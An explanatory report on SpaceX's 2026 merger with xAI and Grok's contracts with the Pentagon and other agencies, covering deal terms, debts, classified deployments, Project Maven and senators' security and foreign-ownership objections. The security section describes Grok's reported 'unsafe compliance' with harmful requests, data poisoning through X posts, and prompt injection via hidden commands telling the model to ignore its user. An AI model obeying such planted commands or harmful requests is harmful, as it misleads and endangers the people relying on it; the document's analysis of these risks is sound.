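# SpaceX's 2026 merger with xAI and Grok's business with the US government

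## The merger and Grok's federal contracts before it

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the artificial intelligence company Musk founded in 2023, which makes the AI model Grok. The US government was already a customer of both. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches of 2025 and builds a satellite network for national security agencies. xAI had won its first award from the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) less than seven months before the deal. Since August 2026 the Pentagon has offered Grok to its staff under the name Starshield, SpaceX's satellite business for government and military customers.

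Supporters of the merger see an experienced contractor taking charge of a young AI company. Critics say it adds security risks and deepens the government's dependence on companies that one man controls. Much of the argument depends on what the merger changed and which federal contracts Grok already had before it.

Grok is a family of large language models, AI systems that answer questions and write text and code. xAI released the first version in November 2023. Since March 2025, xAI has also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Grok can draw on X's posts when it answers, and users publish about 350 million of them a day. Grok for Government is the version that xAI sells to public agencies.

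Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet network, had about 9,600 satellites in low orbit and 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Governments and militaries also buy the service. Starshield is a separate, more secure network that grew out of the same engineering. SpaceX develops it for the US government, mostly under fixed-price contracts. These figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the best public record of the merger, which the company filed on 1 June as a disclosure document before selling shares to the public.

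### The terms

SpaceX and xAI signed the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (SpaceX, 2026) on 31 January and set the closing for 2 February. xAI merged in turn with two shell companies that SpaceX had created for the purpose. It became X.AI Holdings LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and so remained a separate legal entity.

SpaceX paid for xAI in its own stock. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*, which cites Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or 0.7165 after SpaceX split its stock five for one on 4 May 2026. xAI employees could instead take $75.46 in cash per share. Investors had paid the same price in xAI's latest funding round, so the merger gave xAI's shareholders no premium over that round. The merger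 valued SpaceX at just under $527 a share, up from $421 in a share sale planned in December.

Accountants class the merger as a deal between "entities under common control", meaning that the same person controlled both sides beforehand. Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X throughout the years the accounts cover (his share of SpaceX's votes was 85.1 percent in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)). SpaceX therefore carried over xAI's assets at their old book values, recorded no new goodwill, and restated its past accounts as though the companies had always been one. By the share counts in its filing, SpaceX already held about 55 million xAI preferred shares before the merger, worth roughly $2 billion at their issue price.

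As the accounting treatment suggests, the merger did not change who controlled these federal suppliers. On both 1 February and 3 February, Musk controlled the company that sold Grok to the Pentagon and the company that launched its satellites. A complaint about his personal sway over federal suppliers therefore applies almost as well before the merger as after it. Complaints about shared money and shared owners are different, because the deal immediately exposed SpaceX to xAI's debts and made xAI's investors SpaceX shareholders. These investors include Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, whose $3 billion investment converted into SpaceX stock, as TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) noted.

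### Why the companies merged

Musk publicly justified the merger by arguing in the announcement that electricity supplies on Earth cannot meet demand from AI even in the near term, and that satellites in near-constant sunlight could run the computers instead. He expected space to become the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, called the idea unproven and largely theoretical, and noted that Musk's post did not mention Grok.

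The plan gives a rocket company a reason to own an AI company. SpaceX would build satellites that carry AI chips and large solar panels, launch them on Starship, its new heavy rocket, and use Starlink to send the results to users on the ground. The scale makes this difficult. SpaceX eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year in orbit, and calculates that this would take thousands of launches and about one million metric tons of cargo annually. Each year's cargo would be about 135 times the roughly 7,400 tons SpaceX had launched in its whole history up to March 2026. Starship had yet to deliver a payload when SpaceX filed these numbers. The company expects its first computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest and warns investors that the venture may never become commercially viable.

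Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX's lucrative government contracts with xAI's billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue. SpaceX's accounts support much of this. In 2025 its AI segment, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while the rest of SpaceX made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The AI segment also spent $12.7 billion on data centers and other capital investment, compared with $8.0 billion for rockets and satellites combined. In 2023 and 2024, little of the segment's revenue came from selling AI, and substantially all of it came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X.

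The merger also left SpaceX responsible for the debts of X and xAI, which totaled about $17.5 billion at the end of 2025 across four loans and one issue of notes. X's loans dated from Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. xAI was paying 12.5 percent interest on its notes and 7.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate on its floating-rate loan. One month after the merger, SpaceX borrowed $20 billion at 0.75 to 1.75 points above the same benchmark and used it to pay off all five debts. These lower rates depended on SpaceX's credit. Taking on the old debts had put SpaceX in technical default on its own bank credit line on the day of the merger, but it had borrowed nothing on the line, and the banks granted a waiver on 2 March.

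The last part of the financial motive was SpaceX's existing plan to list on the stock market, which The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, said would likely raise up to $50 billion. As a separate company, xAI would have had to keep raising private money on its own, but as a subsidiary it could draw on the proceeds of the listing. The terms of the $20 billion loan required SpaceX to use proceeds from a listing to repay it within six months, so investors who bought SpaceX shares would help repay debts that began with X and xAI.

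The timing supports the financial explanation. SpaceX refinanced the debts within a month and sold shares within five months, while the first orbital data centers are years away. The two motives are compatible, though, because if Musk believes in computing in orbit, he needs a company that can launch the hardware and pay for it in the meantime.

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with xAI for Pentagon work, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in xAI's data centers on the ground. The agreement runs through May 2029, but after the first three months either side can leave on 90 days' notice. A full year at that rate would bring in $15 billion, nearly five times what the AI segment earned in 2025. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing did not mention the departures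 of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Those departures matter to federal customers as well as investors, since they depend on the people who maintain the model.

### What Grok had already won

xAI entered the federal market on 14 July 2025. That day it announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic and Google as well, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already had an award under the same program, and each company's contract had the same ceiling, according to the trade outlet DefenseScoop. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and the amount it actually orders can be far lower. Even the full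 $200 million would have covered less than two weeks of the AI segment's operating loss for 2025. The award was worth more to xAI as an entry into government than as income.

xAI launched its government division the same day. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that it had also joined the schedule of the General Services Administration, the agency that arranges purchasing for much of the federal government. A schedule is a catalog of products on terms that the agency has already negotiated, so a listing there opened Grok to civilian departments without a separate contract negotiation for each.

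In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon award. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was working for the government earlier that year. Her office's press release, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said the contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. This is thin evidence of favoritism, since it is a secondhand account from one unnamed former official and describes only a late entry. The identical ceilings also suggest that xAI got no better financial terms than its rivals, but they do not explain why it joined the list so late, which was Warren's question.

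Later that month the General Services Administration agreed to a price of $0.42 per organization for Grok, good until March 2027. At that price, four hundred agencies would pay xAI a total of $168. The offer makes sense only as a way to get civil servants used to the product before charging agencies full price. Because of the merger, a SpaceX subsidiary will now set the terms when the offer ends.

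xAI's next agreement, on 22 December 2025, was again with the Pentagon, which called itself the War Department in the announcement. The agreement was to put Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal website for commercial AI models, which serves about 3 million military and civilian personnel. The Pentagon aimed for a first deployment in early 2026, at what it calls Impact Level 5.

Impact Levels (IL) are the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of the data that a cloud service may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, which the government labels Controlled Unclassified Information, such as a soldier's medical file or the technical drawing of an export-controlled aircraft part. IL6 covers classified networks for Secret data, such as a military plan, and IL7 covers more restricted classified networks, such as those that carry Top Secret intelligence reports. Under the December agreement,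 a logistics officer could therefore use Grok to summarize a sensitive supply contract but could not enter a Secret deployment order.

The Pentagon also promised its staff real-time information from X through Grok, and called this a "decisive information advantage" without citing any test or comparison. xAI could offer the feature only because it owned X, so the combination of Musk's businesses was already part of the sales pitch before the merger with SpaceX.

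In January 2026, Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site that the Pentagon would use Grok on its networks. SpaceX did not yet own xAI, so the location suggests that the Pentagon's leadership already thought of Musk's companies together. But xAI had won all of these agreements as a separate company, so none of them was a benefit of the merger.

SpaceX's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 (SpaceX, 2026), after an offering that Bloomberg Government put at $75 billion. The company renamed xAI to SpaceXAI in July and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October.

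## The case for SpaceX as the government's supplier of Grok

Supporters make two main arguments for buying Grok from SpaceX. The first is that SpaceX has built secret satellites for the government for years, so an experienced defense contractor now backs a young company's model. The second is that the Pentagon wants several AI suppliers, so that no single company can hold up its work by failing or refusing a task. In June 2026 the Justice Department also told a federal court that American forces had already used Grok in war.

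### SpaceX's record

In 2021 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, gave SpaceX a classified $1.8 billion contract for hundreds of Starshield satellites, according to Built In's *Inside Elon Musk’s Government Contracts*. *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a recent Space Force agreement, worth up to $4.16 billion, pays SpaceX to help develop a system for tracking moving aircraft from orbit. SpaceX advertises on its website that Starshield can "host classified payloads and process data securely" (quoted in Defense Daily). xAI had no comparable history when SpaceX bought it.

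SpaceX can pass on some of this experience, mainly through people who already know how to work on secret programs. SpaceX's *AI Engineer, Special Programs* (2026), a job advertisement first posted in May, sought engineers with active Top Secret clearances to connect Grok models to federal systems and test the models' performance. Two weeks after the merger, the two companies were also competing together in a secretive Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

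The argument is weaker for the model itself, because SpaceX's success with satellites is little evidence that Grok gives accurate answers. In March 2026, according to Gizmodo, Musk said that Grok had to be "rebuilt from the foundations up". The Pentagon had agreed weeks earlier to use it on classified networks.

### Classified use and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already planning to put Grok on classified networks before SpaceX owned it. In his January speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, Hegseth said Grok and Google's Gemini would go onto all classified and unclassified military networks that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. He also named Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the Pentagon's AI chief, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes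 Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

That month the Pentagon also began requiring AI companies to renegotiate their contracts. The Pentagon would accept no limits on use beyond those in US law, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Anthropic had the most to lose, because Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. The company insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

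xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use" and signed an agreement covering classified systems, which Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) confirmed on 23 February, three weeks after the merger. Defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could fully do so.

The Pentagon can more easily rely on a supplier that adds no limits of its own, since no executive can block a lawful mission. But the Pentagon also accepted terms other than xAI's. Within days it reached an agreement with OpenAI on classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines", including a ban on mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

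At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers considered threats to national security. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal court temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

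In late August the court ruled for Anthropic. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company, had denied it due process and had unlawfully designated it a supply-chain risk. The judge did not accept that officials genuinely feared sabotage. The Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after acting against it, and the government was still discussing sensitive uses of the company's new model, Mythos.

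The ruling complicates the claim that the Pentagon was broadening its choice of suppliers, because while the Pentagon was bringing in Grok, it was unlawfully driving out Anthropic, whose model it reportedly used most. The ruling does not directly undermine xAI's agreement, since xAI signed it before the government punished Anthropic.

### Eight companies and vendor lock

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and the startup Reflection to deploy AI on its classified IL6 and IL7 networks. Oracle joined a few hours later. According to a Pentagon spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon disclosed no start dates or payments, so the announcement is evidence of approval rather than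 use.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the policy that day by saying "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was describing vendor lock, in which a customer can't change supplier without heavy cost or delay. The Pentagon had just experienced this when it fell out with its only supplier of a classified model. It had no ready replacement and was still using Claude in the war against Iran in March. If several models run on the same network, a dispute with one company does less damage.

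This is a good argument for having Grok on classified networks, whoever owns it. The Pentagon has fewer models to choose from than the list of eight suggests, because several of the companies mainly supply cloud computing or chips. Stanley later counted three models suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, including Grok, so losing one would matter. But the merger added no new model, because xAI was already a Pentagon supplier, and it left the Pentagon with one fewer independent company to buy from.

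SpaceX also tried to sell the Pentagon computing power. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the two were discussing a deal for data center capacity to run AI models, which could be worth billions of dollars. Chen (2026), in *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal*, called this a possible expansion from launches and satellite communications into AI infrastructure. The Pentagon wanted capacity for the National Security Agency and for service members' everyday use of AI, according to Edwards, and was seeking $30 billion in its 2027 budget for a program to buy advanced AI chips. The Journal's sources warned that the talks could fall through, and no signed deal appears to have become public since.

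### Starshield AI and the launch on GenAI.mil

On 31 August the Pentagon launched "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" on GenAI.mil, for sensitive unclassified data at IL5. The Department of War suggested uses such as market research for purchasing staff and supply chain management for logisticians. It also reported that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil since December, but the site had offered only Gemini until the launch, so that figure does not measure demand for Grok.

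The launch came months after the Pentagon's target of early 2026, but the merger probably did not cause the delay, since OpenAI had not been through a merger and waited just as long. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials promised in December 2025 that Grok and ChatGPT would soon join the site, and that both arrived on 31 August with the same IL5 clearance. Some military staff may have had Grok earlier by another route, since Axios described it in February as available on unclassified systems.

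In its announcement, the Pentagon credited the addition of Grok with "eliminating vendor lock". Going from one model to three gives staff a choice, but the Pentagon also promoted Grok's persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", which store an office's working methods. The more of these an office builds, the more it may have to rebuild if it switches models.

Starshield AI seems to be a brand and a team inside SpaceX rather than a separate legal entity. The name was in use by April 2026, when another SpaceX job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, described work on "Starshield AI capabilities" for federal agencies. The May advertisement lists SpaceX as the employer, Starshield as the program and "Starshield AI Engineering" as the department. SpaceX's *Mission Integration Engineer, AI (Starshield)* places Starshield "within Special Programs", the company's national security business.

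It is harder to establish who holds the contracts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026), the Pentagon signed its original contract with Starshield AI, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) named SpaceXAI in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Both probably used later names for the party to xAI's July 2025 award. xAI survived the merger as a subsidiary, so it could have kept that contract, and press reports also named it as the party to the February agreement. The Pentagon named SpaceX in May and Starshield AI in August, but its August announcement did not identify the contract or the legal entity providing the service.

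### Grok in Project Maven

The boldest claims for Grok come from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, xAI was powering Colossus 2, a data center for Grok, with 27 turbines that had no air permit. xAI argues that the turbines are exempt because they are temporary and mobile, and the state's environmental agency agreed that they needed no permits. The NAACP asked for penalties of $124,426 per day of violation and an order to stop the turbines until xAI obtained permits.

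On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. The department argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the suit threatened national security, and attached a sworn statement from Stanley. He wrote that the military relies on the Grok Gov Model, a version of xAI's commercial products with features "found in no other frontier AI model". Its functions include military planning, writing reports, predicting supply needs and managing personnel, according to the passage quoted by Fields (2026) in *Pentagon AI chief*.

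Stanley also swore that Grok is in use in Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, he credited the program's software, Maven Smart Systems, with enabling US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran, and credited Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency". eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* also reports that he credited Maven with the 2,000 targets and Grok with the efficiency gain.

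Grok is one component of Maven, a larger system built by the software company Palantir. The Justice Department's lawyers conflated the two when they wrote that Grok, "through" Maven, had enabled the strikes, and several news outlets repeated the claim. The lawyers did not say how many of the 2,000 targets involved Grok, what it did in those cases, or how its results compared with Claude's.

The timing also makes Grok's role uncertain. The government has not said publicly when Grok was added to Maven, which originally ran on Claude. The war began in late February, within days of the report that xAI had signed its classified agreement. In its March complaint, Anthropic still described Claude as reportedly the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified systems. If the 96 hours fell at the start of the war, xAI had less than two weeks to get Grok into a working targeting system, and Claude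 probably did much of the work. If they fell later, Grok could have had a larger role.

The Justice Department wrote the brief to keep a data center powered, so its lawyers had good reason to make Grok sound indispensable. The basic claim, that Maven uses Grok, is fairly credible because Stanley made it under oath. The larger claims deserve less trust, partly because the lawyers also argued that the court had no power to review the government's reasons for seeking dismissal. If the judge agreed, nobody would have to test Stanley's statements.

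Stanley's warning was mostly about a future shortage of electricity or computing capacity, which he argued could stop the military from deploying and upgrading Grok and severely affect many of its tools. Yet SpaceX had just agreed to rent capacity in xAI's data centers to Anthropic, so xAI apparently had computing power to spare. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later talk of eliminating vendor lock, because if trouble at one company's data center would severely affect military tools, the Pentagon already depends heavily on that company.

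### Before and after the merger

On one view, the merger changed little because Grok's federal business was already under way. The table compares that business before and after 2 February 2026.

| | Before the merger | After the merger | Did the merger cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting party | xAI | xAI in February, SpaceX in May, "Starshield AI" in August | Yes for the names; the legal holder of the later agreements is unclear |
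| Product name | Grok for Government | Starshield AI's Grok for Government | Yes |
| Managers | xAI's own founders and staff | A Starlink engineer runs the team that trains Grok | Yes |
| Financing | Private investors and expensive debt | SpaceX's cheaper credit and stock market listing | Yes |
| Classified access | Promised in January | Agreements in February and May; in use in Maven by June | Probably not |

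The view is strongest on access to government. Hegseth promised classified access while xAI was still independent, and the Pentagon then needed an alternative to Claude. OpenAI had no new owner, yet it signed its own classified agreement within days of xAI, appeared on the same list in May and joined GenAI.mil on the same day. xAI's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms explains its small lead in February better than SpaceX's reputation does. SpaceX may have helped in private, but the public timeline shows no clear advantage.

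The merger did change the company behind Grok. In June, Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who joined SpaceX in 2021, took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). SpaceX was not responsible for every staff change. AFP's *xAI sees key staff exits, Musk promises moon factories* (2026) reported that half of xAI's founders had left by 11 February, but only two of them had resigned that week.

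The merger's biggest advantage was financial. Before it, xAI depended on private investors, who valued the company at $200 billion in September 2025 (Seddiq, 2025, *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*). Afterwards it had access to SpaceX's credit and the proceeds of the June listing, so federal customers have less reason to worry that their supplier will run out of cash. SpaceX also agreed in June to pay $60 billion in stock for Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, nearly a quarter of what it had paid for xAI. Musk had said in May that a new Grok model had trained on a lot of Cursor data, so the merger may eventually affect the quality of the model that federal staff use.

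## The case that the merger adds security risks

Within six weeks of the merger, Democratic senators sent the Pentagon security objections. Some argued that Grok is too unreliable and too easy to manipulate for military networks. Others argued that foreign investors, possibly including Chinese ones, own part of a company that holds military secrets. The alleged Chinese stakes and most of Grok's faults predate the merger, but the merger turned xAI's foreign investors into SpaceX shareholders and made a defense contractor the parent of the company that runs Grok.

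### Where the warnings about Grok came from

On 15 March, three weeks after xAI's agreement on classified systems became public, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that Grok's "apparent lack of adequate guardrails could pose serious risks" to troops and to classified systems. She cited warnings from the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration. Her ten questions included whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it tests other purchases, and whether it planned to use Grok in critical operations. Stanley in effect answered yes to the second question in a sworn statement about Project Maven in June.

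Both warnings come from a Wall Street Journal article, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, published on 27 February 2026. Unnamed people told the newspaper that the NSA had reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. The review is classified, and the sources did not describe the concerns, but they said the review had discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

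The General Services Administration gave a more specific warning in an internal report, which found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This presumably means that Grok obeyed harmful requests when testers ran it without extra safety filters. The agency had approved Grok for use across the government in September 2025, yet it kept the model off USAi, its site where civil servants try out AI models. Agency officials were told to add xAI's logo to USAi, but in late February the site still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

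Two groups inside the Pentagon also had doubts. Under President Biden, its AI office declined to use Grok, partly because xAI made it hard to trace the model's training data and had done too little red teaming, in which a developer attacks its own system to find weaknesses. Later, a team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos to superiors about Grok's safety. Johnson resigned in February 2026. The newspaper's sources said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. He did not confirm this and pointed the reporters to a post praising his team.

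Several offices reached similar conclusions under two administrations, which makes the warnings hard to dismiss as politics. But nearly all the public evidence comes from anonymous sources in one article. Warren's letter and the campaign group Public Citizen's statement, *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, repeat the findings without independently confirming them. The NSA's review also dates from November 2024. xAI has released several new models since then, and nobody has said publicly whether the NSA tested them.

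Grok's public record gave the senators further reasons for concern. In the summer of 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. Around the turn of the year, users had it make sexual images of real people. Warren cited an estimate of more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Quartz's *SpaceX wants an AI platform story for investors. Buying xAI delivers it* reports that 35 state attorneys general urged xAI in January to do more to stop this. xAI said it had added restrictions. All of this happened before the merger and involved the public version of Grok.

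### How Grok could leak secrets or mislead its users

Warren's first fear was a leak. When an officer types a question into Grok, the servers that run the model may log it, and anyone with access to the log could read it. If xAI trained a new model on the log, that model might repeat parts of it to other users. Warren pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok chats had appeared in Google searches in 2025. Those chats came from the public service, so they are evidence of carelessness at xAI but not of a flaw in the military version. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in September that the military version of ChatGPT will keep data inside its own environment and will not train on it, but reported no such promise for Grok.

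The possible damage from a leak is also growing. Lopez reported that in January, Hegseth gave the military services 30 days to list their data, including data from intelligence units, so that AI systems could use it.

Six senators raised the security concern that depends most on the merger in a letter of 9 February, published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026). They asked whether X or any other outside party would see the Pentagon's prompts, outputs and logs, and what the Pentagon would do about SpaceX, "a current defense contractor", potentially gaining access to them.

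An official using Grok to compare bids for a satellite launch might paste in the prices of SpaceX's competitors. A SpaceX subsidiary would then hold the log of that conversation, and SpaceX could learn what prices it had to beat.

Critics had a similar worry before the merger. InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* reports that Musk's government cost-cutting team was using Grok on federal data in 2025, and that specialists told Reuters this could give him non-public information about contracts at agencies he did business with. The merger made the conflict more direct, because SpaceX and xAI now share managers and staff as well as an owner. The Pentagon could solve much of the problem through contract terms, such as barring SpaceX's bidding teams from Grok's logs. It may already have done so, but the terms are not public.

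Critics also fear data poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulated material in a model's training data. A foreign intelligence service could flood the internet with false claims about the range of one of its missiles. If xAI collected enough of them for training, Grok might give the wrong range as fact, with no sign of where it came from. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Wall Street Journal that recent tests showed it to be more vulnerable to this than other models. X is an obvious place to plant such material, since anyone can post there and SpaceX says in its filing that it develops its AI partly with users' posts. xAI already owned X before the merger, so the merger did not create this risk.

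Live posts from X could mislead users much faster than posts used in training. If Grok searches X while it writes an answer, a false report of an attack could reach a military planner within minutes. A post could also contain a hidden command telling Grok to ignore its user's instructions, a trick called prompt injection. The Pentagon advertised live information from X in December 2025, but the August launch list quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* doesn't include it. If the Pentagon dropped the feature, military users are safer but have lost something no other supplier offered.

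The General Services Administration's complaint about "unsafe compliance" also matters for security, because a model that obeys too readily might help a disgruntled employee plan sabotage or follow a malicious command buried in a document it was asked to summarize. Compliance is useful for some military work, though. US officials found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games, and a model that refuses to discuss violence is of little help in planning a strike. The consumer scandals are therefore weaker evidence against military use than they first appear, but obedience to hidden commands is a serious flaw in any setting.

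### What the Pentagon has answered

The Pentagon publicly responded to the warnings without addressing the specific findings. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Wall Street Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI and looked forward to deploying Grok. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior General Services Administration official, said his agency rigorously evaluates AI models, including xAI's, but he did not address the specific findings either.

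The Pentagon's more substantial answer is accreditation. The Department of War says on its GenAI.mil page that all the tools there are certified at IL5, "making them secure for operational use". IL5 accreditation mainly concerns the computer system around the model. Assessors check, for example, who can log in, how the system encrypts data, and whether it keeps military data apart from other customers' data. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that the approval does not show which model is more accurate or better suited to a task.

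| Feared problem | Does IL5 accreditation deal with it? | Did the merger create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal prompts or files | Largely | No |
| SpaceX staff see the Pentagon's prompts | Partly; it also depends on unpublished contract terms | Partly, since Musk already controlled both companies |
| False material in the training data | No | No |
| False or malicious posts on X reach users | Only if the system blocks live access to X | No |
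| Grok obeys harmful or hidden commands | No | No |

IL5 covers only unclassified data, while the senators were mostly worried about classified networks. The Pentagon approves those separately and has not published any tests of Grok on them.

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, asking for the full text of the agreements with all eight companies that the Pentagon had cleared for classified networks. She also asked how xAI's February terms differed from the May ones, and what tests the Pentagon runs to compare models. She wrote that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

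In March, Warren asked for a copy of xAI's February agreement, and her July questions imply that she still did not have it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since replied to her or ever answered the six senators. It may have replied in private, particularly about classified work. But its public silence weakens its case, because it could describe its testing in general terms without revealing secrets.

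### The alleged Chinese stakes in SpaceX

Warren and Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, raised the ownership objection on 5 February, three days after the merger (Warren and Kim, 2026). They wrote that the "mere proposition" of China having leverage over SpaceX was "an unacceptable risk", and asked the Pentagon to review the company's foreign ownership immediately.

Their evidence came mainly from court records that the news organization ProPublica reported on in 2025. Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor close to SpaceX's leadership, testified that he had several times routed money from China through the Caribbean to buy SpaceX shares. He also said that he knew of many other Chinese shareholders. Typically, the money passes through a company in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands and then into an American fund, so only the fund appears in SpaceX's records. According to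 the reports, some Chinese investors also held shares directly.

The largest deal that the senators described was a $50 million investment that LEO Group, a Chinese company, tried to make in 2021. SpaceX canceled it soon after it became public. SpaceX was worth more than $70 billion for most of that year, so the money would have bought less than 0.1% of the company. The senators acknowledged that nobody outside SpaceX knows how much of the company Chinese investors own or whether they have any influence over it.

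A small private investor cannot outvote Musk but might receive confidential information about contracts or suppliers, which is the senators' more plausible fear. They offered no evidence that this had happened, but Kahlon's testimony is a good reason to check, because the offshore funds make it hard for anyone outside the company to rule it out.

### How the government checks foreign ownership

The government has two main ways of checking. The first is its rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which apply to companies that handle classified information. To get the facility clearance it needs, such a company must declare, among other things, any foreign investor with 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, any foreign directors, and significant foreign debts or income.

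The Pentagon's security agency then decides whether a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to influence the company in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. If so, the company must accept limits. For a minority investor with no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government may require approved US citizens to run it in the owner's place. The company must also report later changes, and it can lose its clearance if it does not address the foreign influence.

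The other check is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It reviews individual deals, mainly those in which a foreign investor gains control of a US business. It can also review a smaller stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. The committee can then clear the deal, impose conditions, or send it to the president, who alone can block it. CFIUS can also examine unreported deals, even after they close.

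The merger by itself was not the kind of deal that CFIUS reviews, because Musk, a US citizen, controlled both companies throughout and no foreigner gained control of either. The share swap is less clear, because it gave foreign investors in xAI part of a new and more sensitive company. CFIUS could review such an investor's stake if the investor also received one of the special rights.

FOCI rules apply more directly because they cover a company for as long as it holds a clearance. SpaceX would have to report any new foreign shareholder above the 5 percent threshold, or any other important change to its earlier answers. Warren and Kim asked whether the Pentagon had ever carried out a FOCI review of SpaceX, but no answer appears to be public.

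### The foreign investors who came with xAI

Other foreign investors besides Humain, the Saudi AI company, probably also received SpaceX shares for their xAI shares. xAI named the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, as investors in its January 2026 funding round. Its December 2024 round included Oman's sovereign wealth fund and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding. Any that kept their shares until the merger in February now own part of SpaceX, unless they have sold since.

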